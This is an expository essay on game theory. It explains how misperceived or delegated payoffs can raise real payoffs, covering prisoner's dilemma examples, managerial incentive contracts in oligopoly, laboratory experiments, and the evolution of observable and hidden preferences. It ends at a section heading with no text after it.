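# When misperceived payoffs help agents cooperate

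## Real payoffs, perceived payoffs and why an error can pay

Game theory studies situations, called games, in which what each party gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties are called players, and a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. Textbook models usually assume that players know their own payoffs, but people and firms often misjudge them or act on some other goal. Someone who decides alone generally does worse as a result. For example, a person who overrates lottery tickets loses money on them. But in some games, players who misjudge what an outcome is worth end up with higher real payoffs than players who judge it correctly.

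### An imaginary bonus

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which this happens. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences for an audience of psychologists.

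A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Here defecting is the best response to both cooperation (5 beats 3) and defection (1 beats 0), which makes it a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does. A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing their action alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for both players to defect, which earns them 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Games like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so, are called social dilemmas.

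Economists call an outcome efficient if no change could help one player without hurting another. By this definition, mutual defection is inefficient and mutual cooperation is efficient. The outcome in which one player gets 5 and the other 0 is also efficient, so an efficient outcome can be unfair.

Now suppose a player imagines that cooperating brings an extra 2.5, which in fact never arrives.

| The player's action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
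|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, real payoff | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, real payoff | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, perceived payoff | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, perceived payoff | 5 | 1 |

Cooperation is dominant in the perceived game. Two players with this delusion both cooperate, and each earns a real payoff of 3, whereas two clear-sighted players would each earn 1. When a deluded player meets a clear-sighted one, the deluded player earns 0 and the clear-sighted player earns 5.

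The size of the error matters too. Any imagined bonus above 2 makes cooperation dominant. With a bonus of 1.5, the player perversely still defects against cooperators (5 beats 4.5) but now cooperates with defectors (1.5 beats 1).

In this game, a player's own delusion always lowers that player's payoff, by 2 against a cooperator (3 instead of 5) or by 1 against a defector (0 instead of 1). The partner's delusion raises it by 3 or 4. Two deluded players therefore do well because each gains more from the other's error than they lose from their own. This leaves the puzzle of why anyone would keep making the error, since each would do better to lose the delusion while the other kept it.

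A little notation keeps the two kinds of payoff apart. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, write a player's perceived payoff as the actual payoff plus a "disposition", a term that can depend on what both players do. In simpler symbols:

U = P + B

P is the real payoff, U is the perceived payoff, and B is the distortion. A player with B = 0 sees the game as it is. Players choose actions to make U large, but their results are always scored in P. Otherwise anyone could be made "better off" by imagining large enough bonuses, and the subject would be trivial. The deluded player who gets 0 from a defector perceives 2.5 but still scores 0.

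### Values, beliefs and delegated goals

The imaginary bonus distorts the value of an outcome, but a player can also value every outcome correctly and be wrong about the other player. Optimism alone doesn't encourage cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that her partner will cooperate does better by defecting and getting 5 instead of 3. But a false belief that her choice influences her partner's can lead her to cooperate. Suppose she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Cooperating then seems to be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so she cooperates.

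*Evolving useful delusions* (Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz, 2014) discusses the finding that people cooperate more readily when they do not yet know their partner's choice, as if their own choice could still affect it. Psychologists call this quasi-magical thinking, because people can act this way without explicitly believing they have such an effect.

The remaining possibility involves no mistake at all. A principal, the party whose real payoffs are at stake, can send a delegate to play and give the delegate a different goal. A delegate who earns a commission of 2.5 for every act of cooperation behaves exactly like the deluded player, while understanding the game perfectly. The distortion lies between the delegate's goal and the principal's interest. (A commission is also real money, unlike an imaginary bonus. A principal who earns 3 and pays out 2.5 has gained nothing unless the delegate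 accepts a lower fixed wage in return.)

### Error or preference

"Misperception" describes a player who expects a bonus that does not exist, but it doesn't fit an altruist, who need not be wrong about anything. Heifetz and colleagues represent altruism by setting B equal to some fraction of the other player's payoff, and spite by making that fraction negative. If an altruist values each unit her partner gets at 0.8 of a unit of her own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 to her, and defecting is worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting is worth 1.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant for her, as it is for the deluded player, and when two such altruists meet, each again earns a real payoff of 3.

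The mathematics is the same in both cases. Kaznatcheev and colleagues write that the altered payoffs in their model can be "misperceptions, emotional biases like inequality aversion, or other ingrained beliefs". Peacock, in *Conclusion*, attributes an intermediate case to the economist Amartya Sen, in which players know their true preferences but act on an "as-if" ranking, such as a moral rule. When both players follow that ranking, they do better by their true preferences.

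The difference between a deluded player and an altruist affects what "real" means and how the player responds to information. For the deluded player, P is what she gets. For the altruist, it is her own money or, in evolutionary models, her reproductive success, and an altruist who ends up with 0 may be poorer without regretting it. A deluded player who is shown the true payoffs will start to defect, but the altruist has no error to correct.

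Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, used this second difference to separate "kindness" from "confusion". Subjects played a social dilemma in groups of five, each with 60 tokens. A token kept was worth one cent to its owner, and a token put into a common fund was worth half a cent to every member of the group. Keeping everything is the dominant strategy, but each person earns only 60 cents if everyone does it, compared with 150 if everyone gives everything. Andreoni compared this ordinary game with a version that paid subjects by their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner down to 65 for the lowest. Since the total prize money was fixed, giving could no longer benefit the group, and anyone who still gave had probably misunderstood. A third version showed subjects their ranks but paid them as in the ordinary game.

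Over ten rounds, an average of 72 percent of subjects gave something in the ordinary game, 57 percent when they only saw their rank, and 26 percent when rank determined their pay. From these figures Andreoni attributed about 43 percent of cooperative choices to kindness and about a third to confusion; the rest could be either. Under payment by rank, the share of subjects who gave something fell from 65 percent in the first round to 7.5 percent in the tenth, apparently because people discovered their mistake. The share whose giving Andreoni attributed to kindness was 25 percent at the start and 27.5 percent at the end, though the amounts they gave shrank considerably.

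These proportions are still disputed. *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* had subjects play with computers, which cannot benefit from cooperation, and also attributed about half of cooperation to confusion. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* put the share much higher. Most of its subjects showed confusion when they played with computers, and more than half said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves.

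Wang and colleagues then reported that only 2.5 to 4 percent of subjects misunderstood the game after a compulsory quiz. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of the subjects in one of those experiments later failed a different question, which asked whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others give (it does not). Some of them may have thought that their own contribution could influence the others within the same round, which would be an error of belief and not of value. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues ran no comparison group with the shorter instructions of earlier studies. It seems safe to say that both error and preference lead people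 to cooperate, and that nobody can tell them apart just by watching someone cooperate.

### How a distortion can help its owner

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the clear-sighted partner defects no matter what, so the deluded player gets nothing back for cooperating. In many other games, the other player's best action depends on what the first is expected to do. Heifetz and colleagues separate two effects of a distortion. The direct effect comes through the player's own actions and is a loss, since the player no longer does what is best for P. The indirect effect comes through the other players, who adjust to the distortion, and it can be a gain larger than the loss. They prove that some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it in almost every game of a broad class.

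The underlying idea is older. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as his limit is unconvincing because the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept. By making himself worse off at every price above $16,000, the buyer gains up to $4,000.

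This is commitment, which means being bound to a way of acting that others can foresee and respond to. It can fail in several ways, most of which Schelling listed himself. If the seller does not know about the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller may find the third party and pay them to release the buyer. And if the seller has meanwhile committed to $19,000, there is no sale and both lose. Even when the tactic succeeds, it creates no new value, because the buyer gains only what the seller loses. The two deluded cooperators, by contrast, are both better off.

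The bet changes the buyer's real incentives, so he is not misperceiving anything. But Schelling saw that an error can have the same effect. Someone who makes a threat that would hurt him to carry out might pretend to believe, wrongly, that it would do him little harm, or might pretend to be vengeful enough not to care. Schelling remarked that the second pretence comes most easily to "the truly revengeful". He thought that the best defense for a person facing a threat may be "genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", because it convinces the other side, though both lose if the other side commits to the threat anyway.

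The economist Robert Frank proposed that emotions bind people in this way. A blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argued that being known to blush can be a great advantage where trust matters. His later book extends the argument to other feelings. According to Collins's (2012) summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

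With the same payoffs as before, guilt could leave a player better off. Suppose one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A second mover who sees the payoffs accurately always defects. The first mover foresees this and defects too, so each gets 1. Now suppose the second mover feels guilt that feels like a loss of 2.5, but only when she defects on someone who has cooperated. If the first mover cooperates, defecting is now worth 2.5 to her and cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates. If the first mover defects, she still defects. A first mover who knows this expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so he cooperates. Both get 3, although only the second mover misperceives the game.

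The guilt has to be conditional in this way. With the original imaginary bonus for cooperating in all circumstances, the second mover would cooperate even after a defection, so the first mover would take 5 and leave her nothing. The guilt also has to be visible, because a first mover who takes her for an ordinary player will defect. An impostor who could blush on cue without feeling the guilt would therefore collect 5.

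*Emotions as strategic signals* describes Frank's thesis that emotions hold people to their threats and promises reliably enough to support cooperation even in prisoner's dilemmas. The article asks how much of the theory can survive once its game-theoretic model is rejected. It ties the model to Gauthier's "constrained maximization", roughly the view that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was advantageous to adopt, and notes that this view has met with devastating criticism. The numbers above show one difficulty for players who move at the same time. If both feel the guilt just described, their perceived payoffs form an assurance game, in which each player's best response is to do whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, and each will cooperate if confident that the other will. If only one feels guilt, the other still has a dominant reason to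 defect, however clearly the first signals that guilt. Frank's argument therefore needs something beyond the one-shot dilemma, such as a partner who moves first or who can choose whom to deal with.

Whether a distortion is useful depends on whether others can see it, what keeps it from being corrected, and who gains and who loses from it. Andreoni's subjects lost much of their confusion within ten rounds, whereas a delegate with a fixed contract has no reason to abandon the goal that earns the commission. The people who lose may not be players in the game. For example, two shopkeepers who both overrate the benefit of keeping prices high can both profit from the mistake at their customers' expense.

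## Managers rewarded for something other than profit

Two shopkeepers who overestimate the benefit of high prices gain from the mistake only while nothing corrects it. A contract can sustain such a distortion, because an employee whose pay depends on sales will care about sales for as long as the contract lasts. In models of strategic delegation, owners first choose contracts that everyone can see, and then their managers compete. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, showed that an owner who wants only profit can earn more of it by giving her manager a different goal. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, compared markets where firms choose quantities with those where firms choose prices.

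Suppose each unit costs 15 to make, and a manager's pay depends half on profit and half on revenue. Costs reduce profit but not revenue, so he acts as if each unit cost 7.5, like someone who underestimates the cost by half. A bonus for each unit sold has the same effect. The bonus need not cost the owner anything overall, because the models assume that she lowers his fixed salary until he earns only what he could earn elsewhere.

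### Firms that choose quantities

Two firms make the same product, and each decides how many units to make. The more they make in total, the lower the price. Suppose the price minus the cost of making a unit is 30 minus their total output. Each firm's profit is this margin times its own output.

A firm's most profitable output is (30 − q)/2 when its rival makes q units. Two undistorted firms therefore make 10 units each, with a margin of 10 per unit and a profit of 100 each. They would earn 112.5 each if both made only 7.5 units, but then either could gain by making more.

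Now suppose one manager underestimates unit cost by 7.5 and the rival knows this. He thinks his best output is (37.5 − q)/2, while the rival's rule is unchanged. The only outputs that satisfy both rules are 15 for him and 7.5 for the rival. The margin falls to 7.5, so his owner earns 112.5 and the rival earns 56.25. The rival cuts output because it expects him to produce more, and his owner earns as much as if she had committed to 15 units before the rival chose.

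The rival's owner can do the same. An owner does best when her manager underrates cost by (30 − d)/4, where d is the amount by which the other manager underrates it. This is 7.5 if the other manager is undistorted. When both managers underrate cost by 6, each owner's choice is the best response to the other's, and each firm makes 12 units and earns 72. The table shows an owner's real profit when each owner either leaves her manager undistorted or has him underrate cost by 6.

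| Own manager | Rival's manager undistorted | Rival's manager underrates cost by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 100 | 64 |
| Underrates cost by 6 | 112 | 72 |

The owners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by distorting her manager's goal, but when both do so, both end up worse off than if neither had. Buyers benefit, since total output rises from 20 to 24 and the price falls by 4. Their gain, measured as the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 200 to 288, while the firms' combined profit falls from 200 to 144. Sklivas likewise found that delegation moves quantity competition closer to perfect competition. Fershtman and Judd add that owners distort less when they are unsure of their costs in advance, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

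### Firms that choose prices

Now let the firms sell different but competing products and choose their prices. A firm that charges p sells 12 − 2p + q units when its rival charges q, and production costs nothing. Its most profitable price is 3 + q/4. Two undistorted firms charge 4, sell 8 units each and earn 32 each. If both charged 6, they would earn 36 each.

An owner in this market wants her rival to charge more, because that sends customers her way. The rival will raise its price by a quarter of any increase it expects from her. So she wants her manager to set a higher price than he otherwise would, and she can get him to do so by charging him for each unit he sells, as if production had a cost. If he acts on an imaginary cost of 0.54 per unit, his price rises to 4.29 and the rival's to 4.07. His owner's profit goes up slightly, to 32.14, and the rival's goes up more, to 33.15.

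If both owners do this, the imaginary cost settles at about 0.55, prices rise to about 4.36 and each firm earns about 33.3. An owner who corrected her manager's distortion while the other kept hers would earn only about 33.2. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each deluded player would gain by losing the delusion. The difference is that here the rival responds to the distortion, and that response adds more to the owner's profit than the distortion takes away.

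Prices are 9 percent higher, and each firm sells 7.6 units instead of 8. By the same measure as before, buyers lose about 5.7 in total, more than the owners' combined gain of about 2.6. Sklivas describes price competition under delegation as closer to collusion.

The two markets differ in how a rival responds. Quantities here are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one firm raises its quantity, the other wants to lower its own. Prices are strategic complements, meaning that when one firm raises its price, the other wants to raise its own too. In both markets the owner wants to move the rival in the direction that helps her. With prices, the rival moves the same way she does, so she has to make the move she wants from the rival, which in a symmetric market also helps the rival. With quantities, the rival moves the opposite way, so she has to make the move she doesn't want the rival to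 make.

### Why a small distortion almost always pays

Heifetz and colleagues show that the owner's advantage does not depend on the details of these markets. Let x be a player's action, y the other player's action, and t the size of the first player's distortion. The real payoff P depends on x and y, and both of these change with t. By the chain rule of calculus,

dP/dt = (∂P/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂P/∂y)(dy/dt)

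The first term is the direct effect of the distortion, and the second is the indirect effect. An undistorted player chooses x to maximize P, so at t = 0 a tiny change in x makes no difference to P (∂P/∂x = 0). The direct effect is therefore zero. Unless the indirect effect is also zero, a small distortion in one direction or the other raises P.

In the quantity market, a small distortion gains the owner much more through the rival's response than it loses her directly. If a manager underrates cost by 0.3, he makes 10.2 units and his rival makes 9.9. Had the rival stayed at 10, profit would have dropped from 100 to 99.96, but the rival's cut adds 1.02, for a final profit of 100.98. The direct loss grows with the square of the distortion, so it eventually catches up with the gain. The owner does best when the distortion is 7.5, where the direct loss is 25 and the gain from the rival's response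 is 37.5. At 15 the two cancel out, and beyond that she earns less than 100.

According to the theorem, in almost every game of this kind and for almost every family of distortions, a player facing an undistorted opponent gets a higher real payoff from some nonzero degree of distortion than from none. "Almost every" has a technical meaning here, which is that exceptions are as rare as a randomly drawn number being exactly zero. One exception is a game in which neither player's action affects the other. Heifetz and colleagues note that the theorem also covers delegates, since the mathematics is the same whether the distortion belongs to the player or to someone the player hires.

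The proof requires actions that can vary continuously, smooth payoffs, and an equilibrium that is not at the edge of what the players can do. It also assumes that they play the equilibrium of the game as they perceive it, which is most plausible if each can see the other's distortion. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet the first condition. With the payoffs used earlier, a small distortion, such as an imaginary bonus of less than 1 for cooperating, changes nobody's behavior.

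Under the theorem, the player who has the distortion gains an advantage, but the players may not cooperate, and the advantage may not last once the other player has a distortion too. The theorem applies to the quantity market, for example, where both owners end up with 72 instead of 100.

### Altruism and spite

The same reasoning applies to people who care about each other's payoffs. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1998) asked whether altruists could do as well as selfish players when only real payoffs count. A trait is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has it, a few newcomers with a different trait do no better. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) describe the model and the dispute that followed. In the model, each player's real payoff is (a − by − x)x, where x is the player's own action, y is the other's, and a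 and b are fixed numbers. Each player also values a unit of the other's payoff at some fraction of a unit of her own.

When b is negative, each player's effort makes the other's more productive, and actions are strategic complements. Bester and Güth found that the stable fraction is then −b/(2 + b), which is positive. If a = 30 and b = −0.4, the stable fraction is a quarter. Two altruists with this fraction earn 360 each, compared with about 352 each for two selfish players and a maximum of 375 each. A selfish player who meets one of these altruists earns 359, which is more than selfish players earn from each other but less than the 360 she would have earned as an altruist.

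When b is positive, actions are substitutes and each player's effort hurts the other. Bester and Güth concluded that pure selfishness is stable in that case, but they had considered only altruism and selfishness. Bolle (2000) and Possajennikov (2000) also allowed spite. The formula −b/(2 + b) then holds for positive b as well, and the stable weight on the other player's payoff is negative. With b = 0.4, the stable player counts each unit the other gets as a loss of one sixth of a unit. She earns 156.5 against a selfish player, slightly more than the 156.25 that each player earns when both are selfish. Two spiteful players earn only 154.3 each. Bester and Güth's result that selfishness is the worst that can happen therefore depended on excluding spite.

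### Contracts that support cooperation

Owners in the quantity market do badly partly because the contracts considered so far are so simple. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, allow the players to use contracts strategically and assume that the contracts are common knowledge: everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. They show that every efficient outcome of the original game can then become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the game between delegates. (A subgame perfect equilibrium is one in which the players' plans remain best responses at every later stage, so nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.)

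Owners could sustain cooperation with contracts that react to the rival's output. Suppose each owner in the quantity market pays her manager only for following a rule: make 7.5 units if the rival makes 7.5 or fewer, and add two units for every unit the rival makes above that. If both managers follow the rule, the only consistent outcome is that each makes 7.5 units and each owner earns 112.5. If one owner instead tells her manager to make 8 units, the rival will make 8.5. The margin then drops from 15 to 13.5, and she earns 108. No other contract earns her more than the rule does, so neither owner has a reason to change.

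Not every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, because an owner will not accept less than she could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner can always guarantee herself at least 1 by appointing a delegate who defects, so the outcome that gives one player 5 and the other 0 is ruled out even though it is efficient. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* therefore calls such results "partial folk theorems", after the well-known theorems on how many outcomes repetition can support. "Efficient" here means efficient for the owners. When each firm produces 7.5 units, total output is 15 instead of 20, and buyers pay 5 more per unit.

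### Secret and renegotiated contracts

All this assumes that rivals can see the contract and that the owner sticks to it. If the contract is secret, the owner has a reason to cheat. Suppose the rival believes that her manager underrates cost by 7.5. The rival then expects her firm to make 15 units, and makes 7.5 itself. Making 15 units would earn the owner 112.5, but her best output is 11.25 units, which would earn her about 126.6. A manager paid only for profit would make 11.25 units, so she would quietly remove the whole bonus. A rival who understands this will not cut output, and both firms go back to making 10 units.

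Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, proves more generally that contracts outsiders cannot see do not change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes. The proof assumes everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions will typically fail. Owners often have to give managers incentives simply to make them work hard or to share risk, and those incentives can commit a manager even though nobody designed them to do so.

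Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, reply that outsiders can often see whether someone has hired a delegate, even if they cannot see the contract. In their example, one player proposes how to split $6 with another, offering her either $1 or $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. Playing for herself, she would accept $1, so he offers $1. But she can hire a delegate for a total cost of less than $4. A "tough" contract pays the delegate for refusing $1 and accepting $5, and a "weak" contract pays for accepting either offer.

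The first player sees only that he now faces a delegate. He can reason that she would hardly pay someone to accept $1 that she could have accepted herself, so the contract must be tough, and he should make the high offer. If the delegate costs her $1 in all, she ends up with $4 instead of $1. But if he thinks the chance of a weak contract is above one in five, the low offer is better for him and she has wasted her money on the delegate. Koçkesen and Ok rule out such beliefs by assuming that people do not hire delegates by mistake, which seems fair for a costly and deliberate decision. They also assume that only one side can delegate and that nobody renegotiates the contract once the game begins. Even then, the delegate creates no value. The second player gains at the first player's expense, and some of the money goes on fees.

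A rival may also learn how a manager behaves without seeing his contract. Heifetz and colleagues point out that in games like the quantity market, players who respond only to each other's last action will reach the same equilibrium as they would if the contract were public. If the distorted manager starts by responding to an output of 10, he produces 13.75. The rival responds with about 8.1, the manager with about 14.7, and the rival with about 7.7, and their outputs approach 15 and 7.5. This gets around secrecy only if the contract stays fixed for long enough, since an owner who can revise it secretly is still tempted to do so. In evolving populations, too, payoff maximizers win out if nobody can ever observe anyone's preferences.

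Delegation contracts can keep their strategic value even when they can be renegotiated. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* examines quantity competition in which owners can revise visible contracts before these become common knowledge. The owners can still use the contracts to reach any market equilibrium that gives them at least the profit they would get from delegation without renegotiation, including the equilibrium with the highest joint profit. But according to *Commitments with Third Parties*, if the principal, the agent and the opponent can all bargain freely after the contract is signed, the principal never does better with an agent than alone. To benefit, she must be able to stop talking to her own agent, or to keep the agent from talking to the opponent.

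### Experiments with owners and managers

Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, tested the quantity model on 72 students in Berlin. Each market had two owners and two managers, who kept their roles for 15 "years". Every year each owner chose between a contract based on profit alone and one with a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw both choices, and then the managers chose outputs. The market was the one described above with all quantities doubled. If neither manager has the bonus, each should make 20 units, and if both have it, each should make 24. If only one has it, he should make 28 and the other 16.

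According to the theory, both owners should choose the bonus, but they rarely did. In one version of the experiment, where the same two firms met throughout and the managers chose output four times a year, owners chose the bonus in 18 percent of cases. They chose it in 16 percent of cases when firms changed rivals every year, and in 27 percent when the managers also chose output only once a year. In the second of these versions, no owner chose the bonus in the last five years.

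The managers' behavior explains why. Managers without the bonus did not cut output as much as theory predicts when their rivals had it. They made between 20.6 and 23 units on average instead of 16, and the managers with the bonus made between 23.9 and 26.3 instead of 28. With fixed pairs of firms, an owner who alone offered the bonus earned an average of 293 points. The theory implies that she would earn about 450, and about 400 if neither owner offered it. Given how managers played, the profit-only contract was the better choice whatever the other owner did. Huck and colleagues suggest that managers dislike earning less than their counterparts and will give up money to prevent it. If so, the managers had a distortion of their own, which removed the owners' dilemma.

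Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, tested both kinds of game with 180 subjects. Each principal chose how much weight, from 0 to 2, her agent put on her payoff. The agent put 1 minus that weight on the other principal's payoff, so any weight above 1 made him want the other principal to earn less. The equilibrium weight was 1.4 with substitutes and 0.6 with complements.

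| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted weight | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Principal's predicted payoff without delegation | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Principal's predicted payoff with delegation | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principal's average actual payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, principals made their agents competitive, as predicted, and lost money as a result. With complements, they could have earned 50% more by making their agents cooperative, but on average they made them slightly competitive. Potters and Yang attribute this to the agents, who cooperated more in that game than their incentives called for. They calculate that if principals had anticipated how agents actually responded, the best weight with complements would have been about 1.1, close to what principals chose. With substitutes, agents also punished competitive rivals, as the Berlin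 managers did, but not enough to make competitive incentives a mistake.

Evidence from real firms is mixed. Potters and Yang cite Kedia (2006), who found that executive pay depended less on profits and more on sales in industries with strategic substitutes, as the theory implies. They also cite Bloomfield (2018), who found that revenue-based pay became more common as quantity-setting industries grew more concentrated, but only after a new rule made firms disclose how they paid executives. That timing fits the idea that rivals must be able to see the contract. Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, estimated how pay varied with profits and sales and could not confirm the model's predictions. In all such studies, causation could also run from pay to the type of competition. Bloomfield had no reliable data on whether pay in price-setting industries encourages collusion, so the case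 in which both owners gain has the weakest support in both field and laboratory studies.

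## Evolving preferences that opponents can or cannot see

A contract can keep a manager's perceived payoffs distorted, but no contract maintains feelings such as altruism, spite or guilt. If these feelings lower people's real payoffs, and people with higher real payoffs leave more children or attract more imitators, the feelings should die out. Güth and Yaari (1992) proposed a way to work out when this happens, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In classic evolutionary game theory, individuals are programmed to play a certain action, and researchers study which actions spread. In the indirect approach, individuals inherit perceived payoffs and choose their own actions.

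### From perceived payoffs to real ones and back

Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, describes two processes that run at different speeds. In the fast process, people with given preferences meet, play and adjust their behavior until it settles into an equilibrium of the game as they perceive it. In the slow process, preferences become more common if the people who hold them get above-average real payoffs in that equilibrium, and behavior adjusts to the new mix. The slow process can represent genetic inheritance or newcomers copying whoever is doing well.

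Suppose a population plays the earlier game, in which one player moves first and the other may feel guilty about defecting on a cooperator. Some people are prone to this guilt, the rest are selfish, and everyone can see who is who. Each person moves first half the time. First movers cooperate with guilt-prone partners and defect on selfish ones, so a guilt-prone person earns 3 when moving second and a selfish person earns 1. Both types earn the same when moving first. If 10 percent of people are guilt-prone, they average 2.1 and the selfish average 1.1. If each type's share grows in proportion to its payoff, guilt-prone people make up 17.5 percent of the next generation and 28 percent of the one after.

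If first movers can't see who is guilt-prone, they have to treat everyone alike, and cooperating is worthwhile only if more than a third of people are guilt-prone. Above that share, first movers cooperate, and selfish second movers earn 5 while guilt-prone ones earn 3, so guilt becomes rarer. Below it, first movers defect and everyone earns 1, whether or not they are guilt-prone.

In Güth and Yaari's game, players knew each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull (2018) report in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* that reciprocity was stable in that game, and that Güth and Kliemt (1998) found that trustworthiness was also stable, provided others can observe it.

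### Allowing every possible preference

Early models included only a few kinds of preference, which can give misleading results, as happened when Bester and Güth left out spite. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, allow every possible preference over the outcomes of a game. Randomly paired members of a very large population play a symmetric two-player game. With probability p, a player sees her opponent's preferences. Otherwise she knows only how common each preference is in the population. Either way, she chooses the best response given her own perceived payoffs.

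A state of this population consists of the types present, their shares, and how each behaves. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the model to players drawn from separate groups, such as buyers and sellers. In that paper, a state is stable if the existing types still do well enough to survive, and behavior stays close to what it was, when a few entrants with a different preference arrive. Entrants who act exactly like the existing types earn the same and can remain. The theory therefore predicts more about which outcomes last than about which preferences lie behind them.

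Dekel and colleagues also define efficiency more narrowly than usual. They call a strategy efficient if no other strategy would give the players a higher real payoff when both use it. In the prisoner's dilemma, only cooperation qualifies. The outcome that pays 5 and 0 does not, because the two players use different strategies.

Dekel and colleagues show that a stable outcome must be efficient if preferences are visible (p = 1) and must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with real payoffs if they are hidden (p = 0). When preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium, meaning one where any player who switched actions alone would do worse, is stable. For outcomes in which nobody randomizes, efficiency is still required when p is slightly below 1, and Nash equilibrium is still required when p is slightly above 0.

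### The prisoner's dilemma at both extremes

Suppose everyone feels the conditional guilt described earlier, but both players now move at the same time. Two such people can cooperate with each other, and will defect on anyone they expect to defect. Then selfish people enter and make up 1 percent of the population.

| Average real payoff | Conditional cooperators | Selfish entrants |
|---|---|---|
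| Preferences visible | 2.98 | 1 |
| Preferences hidden | 2.97 | 4.96 |

If the cooperators can recognize the entrants, they defect against them, and an entrant earns 1 from every partner. Otherwise they keep cooperating with everyone, because 99 in 100 partners still cooperate, and an entrant earns 5 from each cooperator.

Guilt is too forgiving to be stable even when everyone can see it. With these payoffs, a guilt-prone player cooperates with anyone who cooperates more than two thirds of the time. An entrant who openly cooperates 70 percent of the time would earn 3.6 against her, while she would earn only 2.1. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) uses a stricter preference in its proofs. In this game, a player with that preference is willing to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate, but prefers to defect if there is any chance that the other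 player will defect. An entrant who defects even occasionally then gets at most 1. Such a population is still vulnerable, because unconditional cooperators also earn 3 in it and nothing drives them out. If they drifted above half of the population, a selfish entrant would earn more than 3.

Strictness doesn't help when preferences are hidden. Once a few defectors are present, nobody can be certain of a partner's preferences, so all the strict cooperators stop cooperating. Mutual defection, by contrast, is a strict equilibrium and therefore stable.

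Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied hidden preferences in general and found that selfish ones are stable in a wide range of environments, as long as the groups that interact are small relative to the population. According to Gamba, this is because when players have correct expectations about how others behave, a selfish player always gets the highest real payoff available, and a player with any other aim can at best equal it.

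Gamba then drops the assumption of correct expectations. In the example, two players take turns, and either can end the game. The first and second players get 1 and 0 if the first ends it at once, 0 and 2 if the second ends it on the next turn, 3 and 1 if the first ends it on the turn after, and 2 and 4 if nobody ends it. Altruists, who want the highest total, never end it. Selfish players who expect others to stop will stop at their first opportunity, so they never discover that altruists would have carried on. With these beliefs, a selfish player averages 0.5 + q and an altruist 3q, where q is the share of altruists. If altruists make up more than a quarter of the population, altruism spreads even though nobody can see who is an altruist. This works only because the selfish players' mistaken belief keeps them from seeing the evidence against it. A few who carried on out of curiosity would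 discover the mistake.

### The secret handshake

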